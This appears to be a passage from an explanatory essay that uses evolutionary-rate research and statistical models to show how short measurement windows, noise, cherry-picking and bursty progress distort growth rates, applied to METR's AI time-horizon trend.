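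The absence of a correlation between elapsed time and the amount of change is a finding about evolution. If small changes simply added up over generations, species separated by a million years should differ more than species separated by a thousand. Sheets and Mitchell think it most likely that change is discontinuous and that a separate long-term process controls the net result. Gingerich agrees that change does not accumulate steadily, but he sees the same slope as ordinary natural selection working within narrow limits.

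Harmon and colleagues divide the possible causes into estimation error, which covers bad measurements and biased samples, and model misspecification, where the data may be fine but the formula for the rate assumes the wrong kind of process. For example, rates measured in darwins or haldanes are constant only if a trait changes in a straight line.

The random walk from the previous section, with steps of 0.1 standard deviations, illustrates this. Its typical difference is 0.2 after 4 generations and 1 after 100, so its rate in haldanes falls from 0.05 to 0.01 even though the steps stay the same size. Biologists who expect a random walk instead divide the squared difference by time, which gives 0.01 over both intervals (0.2² / 4 and 1² / 100). But for a trait that increases by 0.1 every generation, the rate in haldanes is constant at 0.1, while the squared rate misleadingly rises from 0.4²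 / 4 = 0.04 to 10² / 100 = 1.

Other wrong assumptions can have the same effect. A model may treat all differences between two DNA samples as permanent, when some are harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed. These temporary differences are a large share of the total between recently separated populations and a tiny share between old species, so the recent rates come out higher. A model may also leave out limits on a trait, or treat clustered events as independent. Harmon and colleagues conclude that error explains part of the pattern, but that at least some of it probably reflects real processes missing from the models. They mention an earlier study in which Kinnison and Hendry used shuffling tests and found a stronger pattern than error alone would produce. That finding is hard to reconcile with O'Meara and Beaulieu's result.

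In *Three modes of evolution?*, the biologist Thomas Hansen, one of Uyeda's co-authors, makes the most specific claim for the slopes. He argues that simple models of a single trait cannot easily explain why the slope shifts from −1 towards −½ over very long periods. A pure random walk has a slope of −½ throughout. A random walk that is always pulled back towards a fixed value has a slope that shifts from −½ to −1, the reverse of what he is trying to explain. He therefore proposes three connected modes of evolution over different lengths of time. In De Lisle and Svensson's description of the hypothesis, the slope should be near 0 over a few generations, near −1 over intermediate periods and about −½ over the longest.

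### De Lisle and Svensson's six datasets

De Lisle and Svensson tested these ideas on six published datasets, which contain between 23 and 5,392 records each.

| Data | Records | Scaling slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate body size | 5,392 | −1.019 | −1.031 to −1.007 |
| Traits under sexual selection | 23 | −1.306 | −1.825 to −0.786 |
| Diversity of fossil groups | 90 | −0.24 | −0.36 to −0.11 |
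| Diversity in family trees built from DNA | 114 | −0.53 | −0.68 to −0.39 |
| Diversity of orders, from their age and number of species | 434 | −1.04 | −1.10 to −0.98 |
| Change within one generation, mostly in fish | 302 | −0.83 | −1.08 to −0.58 |

Adding 1 to the body-size slope of −1.019 gives −0.019 for change against time, which is nearly flat. Gingerich's fossil lineages, a different dataset, also gave −1.019. A slope slightly below −1 would mean that changes were a little smaller over longer intervals. A single random walk could not produce that on average, but a collection of many species can if the species studied over long periods happen to evolve slowly. Although the overall slope is nearly flat, De Lisle and Svensson found that change had a weak negative relationship with time up to about 72,000 years and increased with time after that.

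The fish data serve as a control because they cover changes within a single generation. Evolution takes place between generations, so these changes must have another cause, such as diet or fishing that removes the largest animals. The rates still fell as the interval grew, with a slope not significantly different from −1, so a negative slope can appear in data that contain no evolution. At the other extreme, the slope of −0.24 for fossil groups means that diversity did accumulate over time, although Reijenga and Close's work is a reason for caution about rates of this kind.

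To test Hansen's three modes, De Lisle and Svensson fitted three connected straight lines to the body-size rates and estimated from the data where each line ended.

| Length of interval | Slope under Hansen's hypothesis | Slope in the data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | About 0 | −0.72 | −0.78 to −0.67 |
| Intermediate | About −1 | −1.19 | −1.22 to −1.17 |
| Long | About −½ | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.13 |

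All three slopes differ significantly from the predictions. A model with seven bends fitted the data much better than the one with two, so the fit gives no particular reason to choose three modes. The traits under sexual selection are also evidence against the hypothesis. They cover only 3 to 26 generations, where Hansen expects a slope near 0, but their slope was −1.3, and its interval excludes 0 by a wide margin.

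The result clearly doesn't match the exact values Hansen predicts, but it is less clear whether the general idea fails. The slope changes with the interval and is steepest in the middle, as Hansen predicts, but it is shallowest over the longest intervals instead of the shortest. The seven bends may also reflect uneven data more than seven processes, since thousands of overlapping comparisons from many species tend to favor a more complicated line. De Lisle and Svensson are also doubtful because different processes can produce the same slope. In their simulations, a population held near a fixed best value had a slope of −1 only when selection was strong and genetic variation fairly high. When the best value moved, the slope usually fell between 0 and −½, which is also where the slope of a random walk falls.

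Their most striking figure is that differences in interval length explain 99.5% of the variation in rate–time relationships across the datasets. It is easy to misread. For each dataset they calculated the covariance between log rate and log time, which by the derivation above equals

Cov(log d, log t) − Var(log t)

They then compared these six covariances with the six variances of log time. The variances explained 99.5% of the differences, while the covariances between change and time explained only 10.6%.

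This comparison has only six points, and the body-size data, which run from single years to hundreds of millions of years, lie far from the rest. Without them, the 99.5% drops to 39%, and the share explained by change and time rises from 10.6% to 29%. The 99.5% also describes covariances, which grow as the intervals become more spread out. A slope is the covariance divided by the variance of log time, which removes this effect. The slopes in the first table range from −0.24 to −1.31, and for rates that really are a change divided by an interval, such differences come entirely from how change accumulates. The 99.5% is therefore good evidence that a strong correlation between rate and interval means little, but not that the slopes are meaningless.

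### Looking at the amount of change first

Both sides accept that the amount of change should be plotted against time before anyone interprets a rate. Uyeda and colleagues did this in 2011, and Harmon and colleagues use it to check whether change and time are related. De Lisle and Svensson recommend it as the more direct method. Gingerich's book *Rates of Evolution* (2019) treats plots of change and plots of rate as interchangeable. De Lisle and Svensson agree that the two contain the same information, but a plot of change does not produce a striking downward line when change is unrelated to time.

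It also makes error easier to spot, because multiplying O'Meara and Beaulieu's formula by t turns the hyperbola h/t into a constant, h. In the example with an error of 0.5 units, the measured changes were nearly level over the two shortest intervals, at 0.51 and 0.6, and then climbed to 1.5 and 10.5. Where the points are level, the measured rate depends almost entirely on the length of the interval. It is close to the true rate where the points climb in proportion to time.

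A level stretch could still be measurement error or real fluctuation. To tell them apart, researchers need a separate estimate of the error, which they can get by measuring several samples of the same population at the same time, for instance. If those samples differ by about h, the high rates over short intervals are mostly error. If they differ by much less, the populations were changing quickly, but the changes did not last.

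## When does a short window inflate a growth rate?

A short window makes a growth rate less certain, but does not by itself make it higher. Errors raise some short-window rates and lower others, and they average out if the minus signs are kept. Rates come out too high when the errors can't average out, for instance because someone drops the minus signs or reports only the fastest window.

### Drift, random steps and measurement error

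A simple model separates the parts of a measured rate. Let y be the logarithm, to base 2, of an AI capability such as the time horizon. Over a window of L years, y changes by

μL + (sum of random steps)

The drift μ is the steady growth rate in doublings per year. A random step is the amount by which progress in a short period runs ahead of the drift or falls behind it. The steps are independent, average zero and have a variance of s² per year. Nobody observes y itself, only a score that differs from it by an error ε, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The growth rate between the two ends of the window is therefore

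R = μ + (sum of random steps)/L + (ε₂ − ε₁)/L

The last two terms average zero, so the average of R is μ whether the window is a month or ten years long. Its spread does depend on the length. Variances of independent quantities add, so the steps contribute s²L to the variance of the change and the two errors contribute 2σ². Dividing the change by L divides its variance by L²:

variance of R = s²/L + 2σ²/L²

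Halving the window doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

Paleobiologists use the same model. Hunt (2006), in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution*, describes a fossil lineage by the mean and variance of its steps, and Hunt and Carrano (2010), in the supplement to a chapter on evolutionary models, add the sampling error of both endpoints. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply drift and random steps to the costs of 53 technologies. The cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year on average, but the yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 15%. Under the model, the cost would rise in about a quarter of all years. Over 33 years, the uncertainty in the average rate shrinks to less than 3% a year. (Farmer and Lafond also found that fast years tend to follow fast years. The spread then shrinks more slowly than the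 formula predicts.)

We can check the formula against Falconer's mice. In the six lines bred for small size, the average rate again hardly changed with the interval, but Gingerich found that the spread of the rates fell from 0.404 over one generation to 0.227 over two and 0.160 over three. If we choose s and σ to match the first two spreads, the formula predicts 0.166 for the third, close to the actual 0.160. Here σ covers any fluctuation that lasts only one generation, including real ones.

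### How noisy is three months of AI progress?

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, spans log₂(729/170) = 2.10 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, so σ is 2.10 / 3.92, or 0.54 doublings.

Suppose that another model came out three months earlier and that its score has an independent error of the same size. Even without any random steps, the standard error of the growth rate (the typical size of its error) is

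√2 × 0.54 / 0.25 ≈ 3.0 doublings per year

The long-run trend is only 1.9 doublings per year. If the true rate matched that trend, the newer model would have a 27% chance of scoring below the older one. The standard error of the measured rate is 0.76 over a one-year window and 0.13 over a six-year window.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a real example of a short window inflating a growth rate. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that its estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier. That is a rate of 6 doublings per year. But in a March review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the 15% of tasks that are public, while most other models' horizons change by 5–10%. METR considers it reasonable to use only the private tasks, and suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. If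 GPT-5.2's horizon stays at about 6 hours, the rate between the two models falls to about 1.6 doublings per year. At the end of a six-year window, the same correction would lower the rate by only 0.12 doublings per year.

The standard error of 3.0 assumes that the two models' errors are independent, but any error they share, such as one in the human times, cancels. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, 2σ² becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 3.0 to 2.1. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because model performance is correlated.

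Fitting a line through more models also reduces the standard error, but less than one might expect. With ten evenly spaced models and independent errors, it is still about 2.1 over three months. METR's fitted rates also become less certain as the window shrinks. On its original set of tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days when the fit starts in 2019 and 129 to 211 days when it starts in 2023. In doublings per year, the standard error rises from about 0.16 to 0.28.

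A shorter window did not always give a faster rate. When Kwa and colleagues measured growth from 2023 to 2025 without the shortest tasks, the rate was within 11% of their main rate for 2019 to 2025.

### Signed and absolute rates

The evolutionary pattern does not carry over directly to AI because most of the evolutionary rates are absolute values, so errors in either direction register as change. The table applies the noise from the Opus 4.5 example to a capability that grows at a constant 1.9 doublings per year, with no random steps.

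| Window | Standard error | Average signed rate | Average absolute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.1 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 3 months | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 0.76 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 years | 0.13 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A plot of the absolute rates resembles Gingerich's plots. As the window lengthens from one month to three months, the rates fall with a scaling slope of about −0.9, even though the underlying growth rate is constant. Beyond a year the slope is close to zero, because the drift is so much larger than the noise that almost no window shows a fall.

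Many evolving traits have little or no drift, so their absolute rates keep falling as the window lengthens, with a log-log slope of −½ if random steps cause the spread and −1 if errors do. Bookstein (1987) argues in *Random walk and the existence of evolutionary rates* that a random walk with no preferred direction has no rate, and divides net change by the square root of time instead. An AI capability that has doubled many times clearly has a direction, so its rate is meaningful.

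In the evolutionary collections, the short and long intervals may also come from unrelated species. But METR's trend comes from a single series, so its long-run rate is the average of the rates over shorter periods. If the past year was faster than the six-year average, some earlier years must have been slower.

### Picking the fastest window

A signed rate can still be too high if people choose which window to report. Suppose someone calculates ten independent rates for a capability whose true growth rate is constant, and reports the highest. If the errors are normally distributed, the reported rate will be on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate.

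In the Opus 4.5 example, the reported rate for one-year windows would be 1.9 + 1.5 × 0.76, or about 3.0 doublings per year. The doubling time would appear to be 120 days with one-year windows and 56 days with three-month windows, instead of 196. Ten years also contain forty separate three-month windows but only ten one-year windows, and the highest of forty independent rates is about 2.2 standard errors too high. Picking among overlapping windows usually inflates the rate less because they share data.

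The same effect can make a baseline too high. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing AI risk. Anthropic would reach it if AI sped progress up to twice the "fastest sustained rate" from before AI contributed much to research. If that rate came from the fastest of the ten one-year windows above, the threshold would be about 6 doublings per year, while twice the true rate is 3.7. Comparing current progress with such a baseline would understate any acceleration. Requiring a sustained rate limits the problem, since rates measured over long windows have smaller errors.

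A window can also be too fast because of where it starts or ends. A new record is a natural moment to recalculate a trend, so many windows end just after a jump. Imagine that a capability grows only through breakthroughs of one doubling each, which arrive at random and average two a year. A window that ends just after a breakthrough contains that one plus the usual number for its length, so its average rate is

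2 + 1/L doublings per year

The measured rate is 6 for a three-month window, 3 for a one-year window and about 2.2 for a six-year window. Starting just before another breakthrough adds a further 1/L, where L is the window's length in years. Leaving out a quiet period at the start, such as the months between the two versions of GPT-4, has a similar effect.

### Records built from noisy scores

Selection also occurs within a frontier series, because a model can set a record by being better or by getting a lucky score. Suppose ten equally capable models come out over six months. The first score is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 0.8 doublings too high, given the noise in the Opus 4.5 example. The record therefore appears to grow at a rate of about 1.6 doublings per year without any progress. Ten more equally capable models over the next six months would raise the record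 by less than 0.2 doublings, because they would have to beat a score that was already lucky.

If true capability rises steadily and developers keep releasing models at the same pace, the excess settles at a roughly constant size and cancels when the score at the start of a window is subtracted from the score at the end. The measured growth rate is too high only if the excess grows, for example because the number of tested models rises or the scores become noisier.

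How models are chosen for the series also matters. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR adds models when it thinks they are likely to push the frontier. Keeping only the models that beat the record would favour lucky scores, but choosing models before testing them does not.

The calculation so far assumes that the errors at both ends of the window have the same average. If the newest score is instead too high by b doublings on average, the measured rate is too high by b/L, and repeating the calculation with other noisy scores would not remove the bias. METR has some evidence of such an error. Its estimates of how long the tasks take people are noisy, so the longest estimates tend to be too high. This matters most for the best models, because their horizons depend on the longest tasks. METR's rough correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40% but has little effect on models before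 Opus 4.5.

An estimate that should be 30% lower is about half a doubling too high. This error adds 2 doublings per year to a growth rate measured over three months, but less than 0.1 to one measured over six years. The correction is very uncertain. When METR added a similar amount of noise to the data, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

### Measures that people follow only while they move

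Researchers often start following a benchmark when models are about to improve on it and stop when the scores approach 100%. Under the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI and METR use, a score rises fastest in the middle, even if the underlying capability improves at a constant speed. With α = 1, going from 1% to 99% takes 9.2 units of capability, an average of 10.7 percentage points per unit. Going from 10% to 90% takes only 4.4 units, or 18.2 points per unit. Measuring only the middle stretch therefore gives a growth rate 70% higher than measuring nearly the whole curve.

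Time horizons avoid much of this problem because they combine tasks of very different lengths on one scale, but they still depend on which tasks are chosen. METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, and acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. If the chosen tasks are unusually easy for the next generation of models, the horizon will rise faster than it would on a broader set.

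Small changes may also go unreported because no one can detect them or thinks them worth reporting. Hunt (2007), in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*, lists limits on the minimum detectable rate among the proposed causes of the evolutionary pattern. If people report growth in a capability only after the capability has risen by half a doubling, the slowest rate they can report is 2 doublings per year over three months, but 0.08 per year over six years. Short windows with slow growth are then missing from the published figures, much as groups with no new species were missing from O'Meara and Beaulieu's simulation.

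### Turning a few months into a year

An annualised rate restates growth over part of a year as if it continued for a full year. If a quantity grows from Q₁ to Q₂ in L years, the annualised growth factor is

(Q₂ / Q₁)^(1/L)

For a three-month window, 1/L is 4. Growth of 38% in three months becomes 1.38⁴, or about 3.6-fold, which matches METR's long-run trend.

Annualising three months of growth means raising it to the fourth power, which compounds any error. In the Opus 4.5 example, the standard error of the change between two scores is 0.76 doublings. If the measured change is too high by that amount, the quantity appears to grow 2.3-fold in three months, or 30-fold when annualised. If it is too low by that amount, the quantity appears to shrink by 18%, or 56% when annualised.

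These errors are equally large in both directions on a logarithmic scale, but as growth factors the overestimates are much larger than the underestimates, and a few very large ones raise the average. If the errors are normally distributed and true growth is 3.6-fold a year, annualised growth would average about 33-fold over three-month windows and 4.2-fold over one-year windows. Averages of annualised growth factors are therefore too high over short windows even if nobody cherry-picks the window. The median is still correct, which is partly why Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost of a technology.

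Averaging doubling times understates growth when the rate changes from year to year. If the doubling time is 100 days in one year and 300 in the next, the average is 200 days. But the growth rates are 3.65 and 1.22 doublings per year, which average 2.43, or one doubling every 150 days. It is safer to average the rates and then convert the result to a doubling time.

### Acceleration and the midpoint of a window

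So far we have assumed that the drift μ is constant. In simulations in *Measuring rates of phenotypic evolution and the inseparability of tempo and mode*, Hunt found that rates can be estimated accurately at any resolution, but only when the model behind them is true. If growth is speeding up, there is no single μ, and rates measured over different windows should differ even with perfect data.

The simplest case is steady acceleration:

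y(t) = a + bt + ½ct²

The growth rate at time t is b + ct, so it rises by c every year. Over a window from t₁ to t₂, the average rate is

[y(t₂) − y(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁) = b + c(t₁ + t₂)/2

This is exactly the growth rate at the midpoint of the window. A least-squares line gives the same result if the points are evenly spaced. For nested windows that all end at time T, the midpoint is T − L/2, so a shorter window has a higher rate only because its midpoint is later.

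METR's three windows are centered on about mid-2022, mid-2024 and the end of 2024. If growth has accelerated steadily, even the 89-day doubling time roughly reflects the pace of growth a year before the window ended.

Suppose the growth rate was 1 doubling per year at the start of 2020 and rose by 0.5 each year, reaching 4 at the end of 2025.

| Window | Length | Midpoint | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
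| 2020–2025 | 6 years | Start of 2023 | 2.5 |
| 2023–2025 | 3 years | Middle of 2024 | 3.25 |
| 2025 | 1 year | Middle of 2025 | 3.75 |
| 2022 | 1 year | Middle of 2022 | 2.25 |
| 2020 | 1 year | Middle of 2020 | 1.25 |

The first three windows are nested, and the shortest of them has the highest rate. But the one-year window in 2020, which is not part of that nested series, has half the rate of the six-year window.

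Comparing windows of equal length at different dates helps distinguish acceleration from this inflation. If growth has accelerated, later windows will tend to show faster growth. If people have inflated short-window rates by dropping the signs, the early short windows will be inflated too, and the rates will show no upward trend. This works only if the windows follow a fixed schedule, such as calendar years, and the measurements are about equally accurate throughout, because a bias that affects only the newest model would still look like acceleration.

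ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, makes a comparison close to this one. Writing in August 2025, he put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 so far. The growth rate rose from 2.0 to 2.7 doublings per year, a difference of 0.7.

That difference is hard to distinguish from noise. Two adjacent one-year windows share the score between them. If that score is one doubling too high, the first rate is too high by one doubling per year and the second is too low by the same amount. The shared score's error therefore counts twice in the difference between the rates, whose variance is 6σ²/L². With σ = 0.54, the standard error is 1.3 doublings per year. Shared errors and fitted lines would reduce it, but the 2025 window covered less than eight months, which would increase it.

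Three-year windows would lower the standard error to 0.44, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.9. But METR's series starts in 2019, so by the end of 2025 it contained only two such windows.

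## Does progress in bursts make the window matter more?

The window matters more if progress comes in rare jumps, because most short windows miss the jumps and show too little growth, while the few that contain one show far too much. But it is hard to tell whether AI progress comes in jumps, because a steady process can look jumpy to people who observe it only now and then, a difficulty paleontologists also have with fossils.

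### Gradualism and punctuated equilibrium

In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued against what they called phyletic gradualism, the view of evolution that most paleontologists had learned from textbooks. In this view, a whole population changes slowly and evenly, over all or most of its range, until it becomes a new species. Fossils should then form long series of intermediate forms, each barely different from the last.

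Continuous fossil series are rare. Darwin attributed this to an extremely imperfect geological record, and later paleontologists did the same. Eldredge and Gould objected that this explanation made gradualism almost impossible to disprove, because paleontologists counted a continuous series as evidence for it and blamed any break on missing rock.

Eldredge and Gould based their alternative on a theory that biologists already accepted for living animals, in which new species arise in small populations isolated at the edge of the ancestor's range. These populations change quickly and in a small area, so collectors will seldom find fossils of the intermediate forms. The new species then hardly changes for the rest of its history. They called this pattern punctuated equilibria and concluded that "many breaks in the fossil record are real."

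Whether change comes in bursts has a large effect on measured rates. If a species lasts 5 million years and changes only in the first 50,000, its rate of change during the burst is 100 times its lifetime average, and its rate in any later window is zero.

*Approaches to Macroevolution* criticizes the use of "punctuated equilibrium" as a blanket term for any sudden change, when it originally described species over geological time. Studies of technology use the term loosely. They look for long periods of little change and short bursts of rapid change, and have no equivalent of the isolated population.

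### What surveys of fossil lineages found

Paleontologists argued for decades over individual cases, sometimes reading the same data in opposite ways. *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis* (Hunt, 2007) replaced these verbal judgments with a statistical comparison, fitting the three models to 251 series of fossil measurements from 53 lineages and recording which model each series supported best.

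| Model | Share of series |
|---|---|
| Directional change | 5% |
| Random walk | 49% |
| Stasis | 46% |

The 5% figure is evidence against gradualism, but it does not establish that change comes in bursts, because none of the three models includes bursts. Hunt also notes that directional change may usually be too brief to detect in fossil samples.

*Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) added models with sudden jumps and with switches from one kind of evolution to another. The share of directional change rose to 13%, partly because the method was better at detecting noisy trends. In series with many samples, the data overwhelmingly favoured the more complex models. Stasis remained common, and according to *Coevolutionary alternation as an ecological cause for stasis*, the later surveys found it in 63% of lineages at some point in their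 history. *Beyond the Traditional Three* compared nine models on 450 series and largely confirmed the earlier results.

Identifying a burst in a single series takes a lot of data. One disputed case is the trilobite *Flexicalymene*, in which the number of rings on the tail changed over about two million years. The original study described a pulse of change, but a later book cited the same fossils as an example of gradual evolution. In the slides *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, Hunt compares four models by their Akaike weights, which measure relative support and add up to 1. A model with one sudden jump between two periods of stasis narrowly has the most support, with a weight of 0.505, followed by a random walk at 0.375, directional change at 0.119 and unbroken stasis at 0.

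### The same long-run rate from small steps or large jumps

Unlike most fossil traits, AI capabilities have a clear direction, so the useful comparison is between steady growth and growth in jumps at the same long-run rate.

Suppose that a capability grows only through jumps of J doublings each, which arrive at random and independently, λ times a year on average. The long-run rate is μ = λJ. The number of jumps in a window of L years has a mean of λL and, for random arrivals of this kind, a variance of λL too. Multiplying the number by J and dividing by L gives the measured rate, whose average is μ and whose variance is

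λJ² / L = μJ / L

In the previous section, the random steps added s²/L to the variance, so s² is now μJ. If the jumps are four times as large and a quarter as frequent, the long-run rate stays the same but the standard deviation doubles. The table shows three capabilities that all grow at 2 doublings per year, measured without error.

| Size of each jump | Jumps per year | Three-month windows with no growth | One-year windows with no growth | Standard deviation of one-year rates | Standard deviation of six-year rates |
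|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 doublings | 20 | 1% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 doubling | 2 | 61% | 14% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 doublings | 0.5 | 88% | 61% | 2.8 | 1.2 |

With jumps of 4 doublings, a randomly chosen three-month window will probably show no progress. If it does contain a jump, the measured rate is at least 16 doublings per year, eight times the true rate. Averaged over all such windows, the measured rate is still 2 doublings per year, so bursts alone do not create an upward bias, but they do give people more extreme windows to choose from.

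Even a six-year window is too short to estimate the rate in the last row precisely, because it contains only three jumps on average. The precision depends on the number of jumps in the window, not the number of models or months.

### How records arrive in nine fields

The calculation assumes that jumps arrive independently. Yin and Wang (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, using 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields. The AI data come from Papers with Code, a collection of benchmark results, and cover 10,439 algorithms for 385 tasks. The other fields include superconductors, protein structures, programming contests, Formula 1 and a laboratory experiment in which people tried to build a faster wheel.

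For each task, Yin and Wang put the attempts in order and marked the ones that beat every earlier attempt. They found three regularities:

- **Waits between records are very uneven.** Their distribution has a heavy tail, which means that extremely long waits are much more common than they would be if each attempt had the same chance of success. Most attempts fall within a few long droughts.
- **Records become rarer, but slowly.** If every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution, the number of records would grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, the two numbers would grow in proportion. The data lie in between.
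- **Records cluster.** A task that has gone a long time without a record tends to wait a long time for the next one, and a recent record makes another more likely soon.

Clustering weakens the usual remedy for noise, which is to collect more data. If records arrived independently, a task with four times as many expected records would have half the relative uncertainty in their number. Yin and Wang found that the variance grows roughly with the square of the average, in which case the relative uncertainty hardly shrinks. Some tasks keep racing ahead and others stay stuck. (Pooling easy and hard tasks would also produce some of this pattern, even if the records within each task were independent.)

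To explain the regularities, Yin and Wang propose a model with two kinds of innovation. A solution consists of many components, each with a score between 0 and 1. A radical innovation draws new scores for all of them. An incremental innovation starts from the best existing solution and redraws one component's score. The next innovator moves on to another component if the new score is better, and tries the same one again if it is worse.

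This produces bursts because each success moves the search to a fresh component, which may be easy to improve. Droughts occur when the current component is already so good that a random draw seldom beats it, and only an occasional radical innovation offers another way forward. In the model, the chance of waiting at least w more attempts is about

1 / (1 + w/n) × 1 / (1 + w/q)

where n is the number of attempts so far and q is the number since the last record. After 1,000 attempts, if the last record came 10 attempts ago, the median wait for the next is about 10 more. If it came 200 attempts ago, the median wait is about 150. The share of radical innovations drops out of this approximation, which may be why such different fields look alike.

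A rule change in some programming contests allowed a partial test. In the early contests, everyone could see the best solutions as they arrived, but later contests hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length, as the model predicts for people who can build on the best solution. Yin and Wang suggest that AI progress should also depend on whether developers share their best systems.

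Their results do not translate directly into growth rates, partly because they count attempts rather than days. In the model, the number of records after n attempts grows like n / ln n. If the total number of attempts doubled every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, the second year would bring about 85% more records than the first, even though each attempt had a smaller chance of setting one. A long run of attempts without a record could also pass quickly if attempts were frequent.

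They also count every record equally, however much it improves on the old one, so a cluster of ten tiny records may add less than one isolated breakthrough. The AI tasks are also a fairly weak test of long-run behaviour, because they average only 27 algorithms each, compared with about 2,800 submissions per competition on the data-science site Kaggle.

### How much of the gain comes in the first year

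M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured dates and the size of gains, both of which Yin and Wang left out. They used 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached. The frontier in a given year was the highest such level so far. They counted a year as an advance if the frontier improved by more than about 26% (0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale).

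An episode is a run of consecutive years of advance. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30.

They then looked at 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total logarithmic gain. If the gain over three years is G, the rate in the first year is 0.793G per year and the three-year average is G/3, so the one-year rate is

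0.793 × 3 ≈ 2.4

times as high. Steady growth would give a ratio of 1. Someone who measured progress in the year of an advance and expected it to continue would predict more than twice the growth that followed over the full three years.

That ratio holds only for windows that begin with an advance. Many other starting years would have a slow first year and a jump later, which would push the ratio below 1. A large first-year share could also arise if advances came at random. If each year had an independent 22% chance of an advance, all advances were equally large, and nothing happened in the other years, then 78% of episodes would last one year. The first year would supply an average of 80% of the gain in windows that begin with an advance. Both figures are within a percentage point of the data. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, however, advances occurred in only about 11% of the years analysed,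 so the 29 would have to be unusually active for this explanation to work.

The wider set also showed little evidence of clustering in calendar time. An advance seemed slightly less likely the longer a capability had gone without one, but this tendency was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.72) once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in how often advances occur. Information about products on sale and competing companies did not help predict the next advance. When they added twenty such indicators to a forecast based only on the frontier's own history, the forecast ranked the years less accurately in 15 of 19 test years.

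Some of the jumps may come from how the frontier is built. For example, a component that improves by a steady 20% a year gains 0.08 a year on the logarithmic scale, which is too little for any single year to count as an advance. But if the catalogue has too few products in one year, the next observed gain covers two years and comes to 0.16, so the steady trend produces an advance that appears to last one year. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge this problem and say that they still need to compare their results with models of smooth progress.

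### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in a much wider range of technologies, partly to judge how likely jumps are in AI. It collected about ninety suggested examples of abrupt progress and found usable data for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which superconductors work.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to cover the same distance:

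jump in years = (new value − last value) / (past yearly rate) − years since the last value

For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain of 200 would equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. The researchers counted any jump of more than 10 years as a discontinuity and any of more than 100 years as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

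Grace (2020) reports that ten events caused large robust discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years, and 48 others caused departures from trends that were too unclear to judge. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends with discontinuities.

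The definition requires a past rate, and the researchers had to choose the window for it. They ordinarily kept the existing trend after one jump, but started a new, faster one if a second jump followed. The measured size of a jump can depend more on this choice than on the event itself. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth had been close to hyperbolic, and compared with that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The land speed record has no robust jumps if the past rate is an average since the first record, but several moderate ones if the rate comes from the most recent stretch.

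The size of a jump in AI time horizons depends on the baseline in the same way. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. A doubling takes 196 days on METR's trend since 2019, so Opus 4.6 came about four and a half months earlier than that trend would predict from GPT-5.2. On the trend since 2024, a doubling takes 89 days, so Opus 4.6 came only one month early.

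Grace found no substantial discontinuity in either of the two AI trends, chess ratings and accuracy at labelling images. This is weak evidence against bursts in AI today, because the test only finds jumps that are large compared with decades of earlier progress. On a trend that doubles every 196 days, the ten years of progress needed for a discontinuity is a factor of about 400,000, so a model could multiply the record by a hundred and still fall well short. Much smaller jumps matter when choosing between a three-month and a one-year window.

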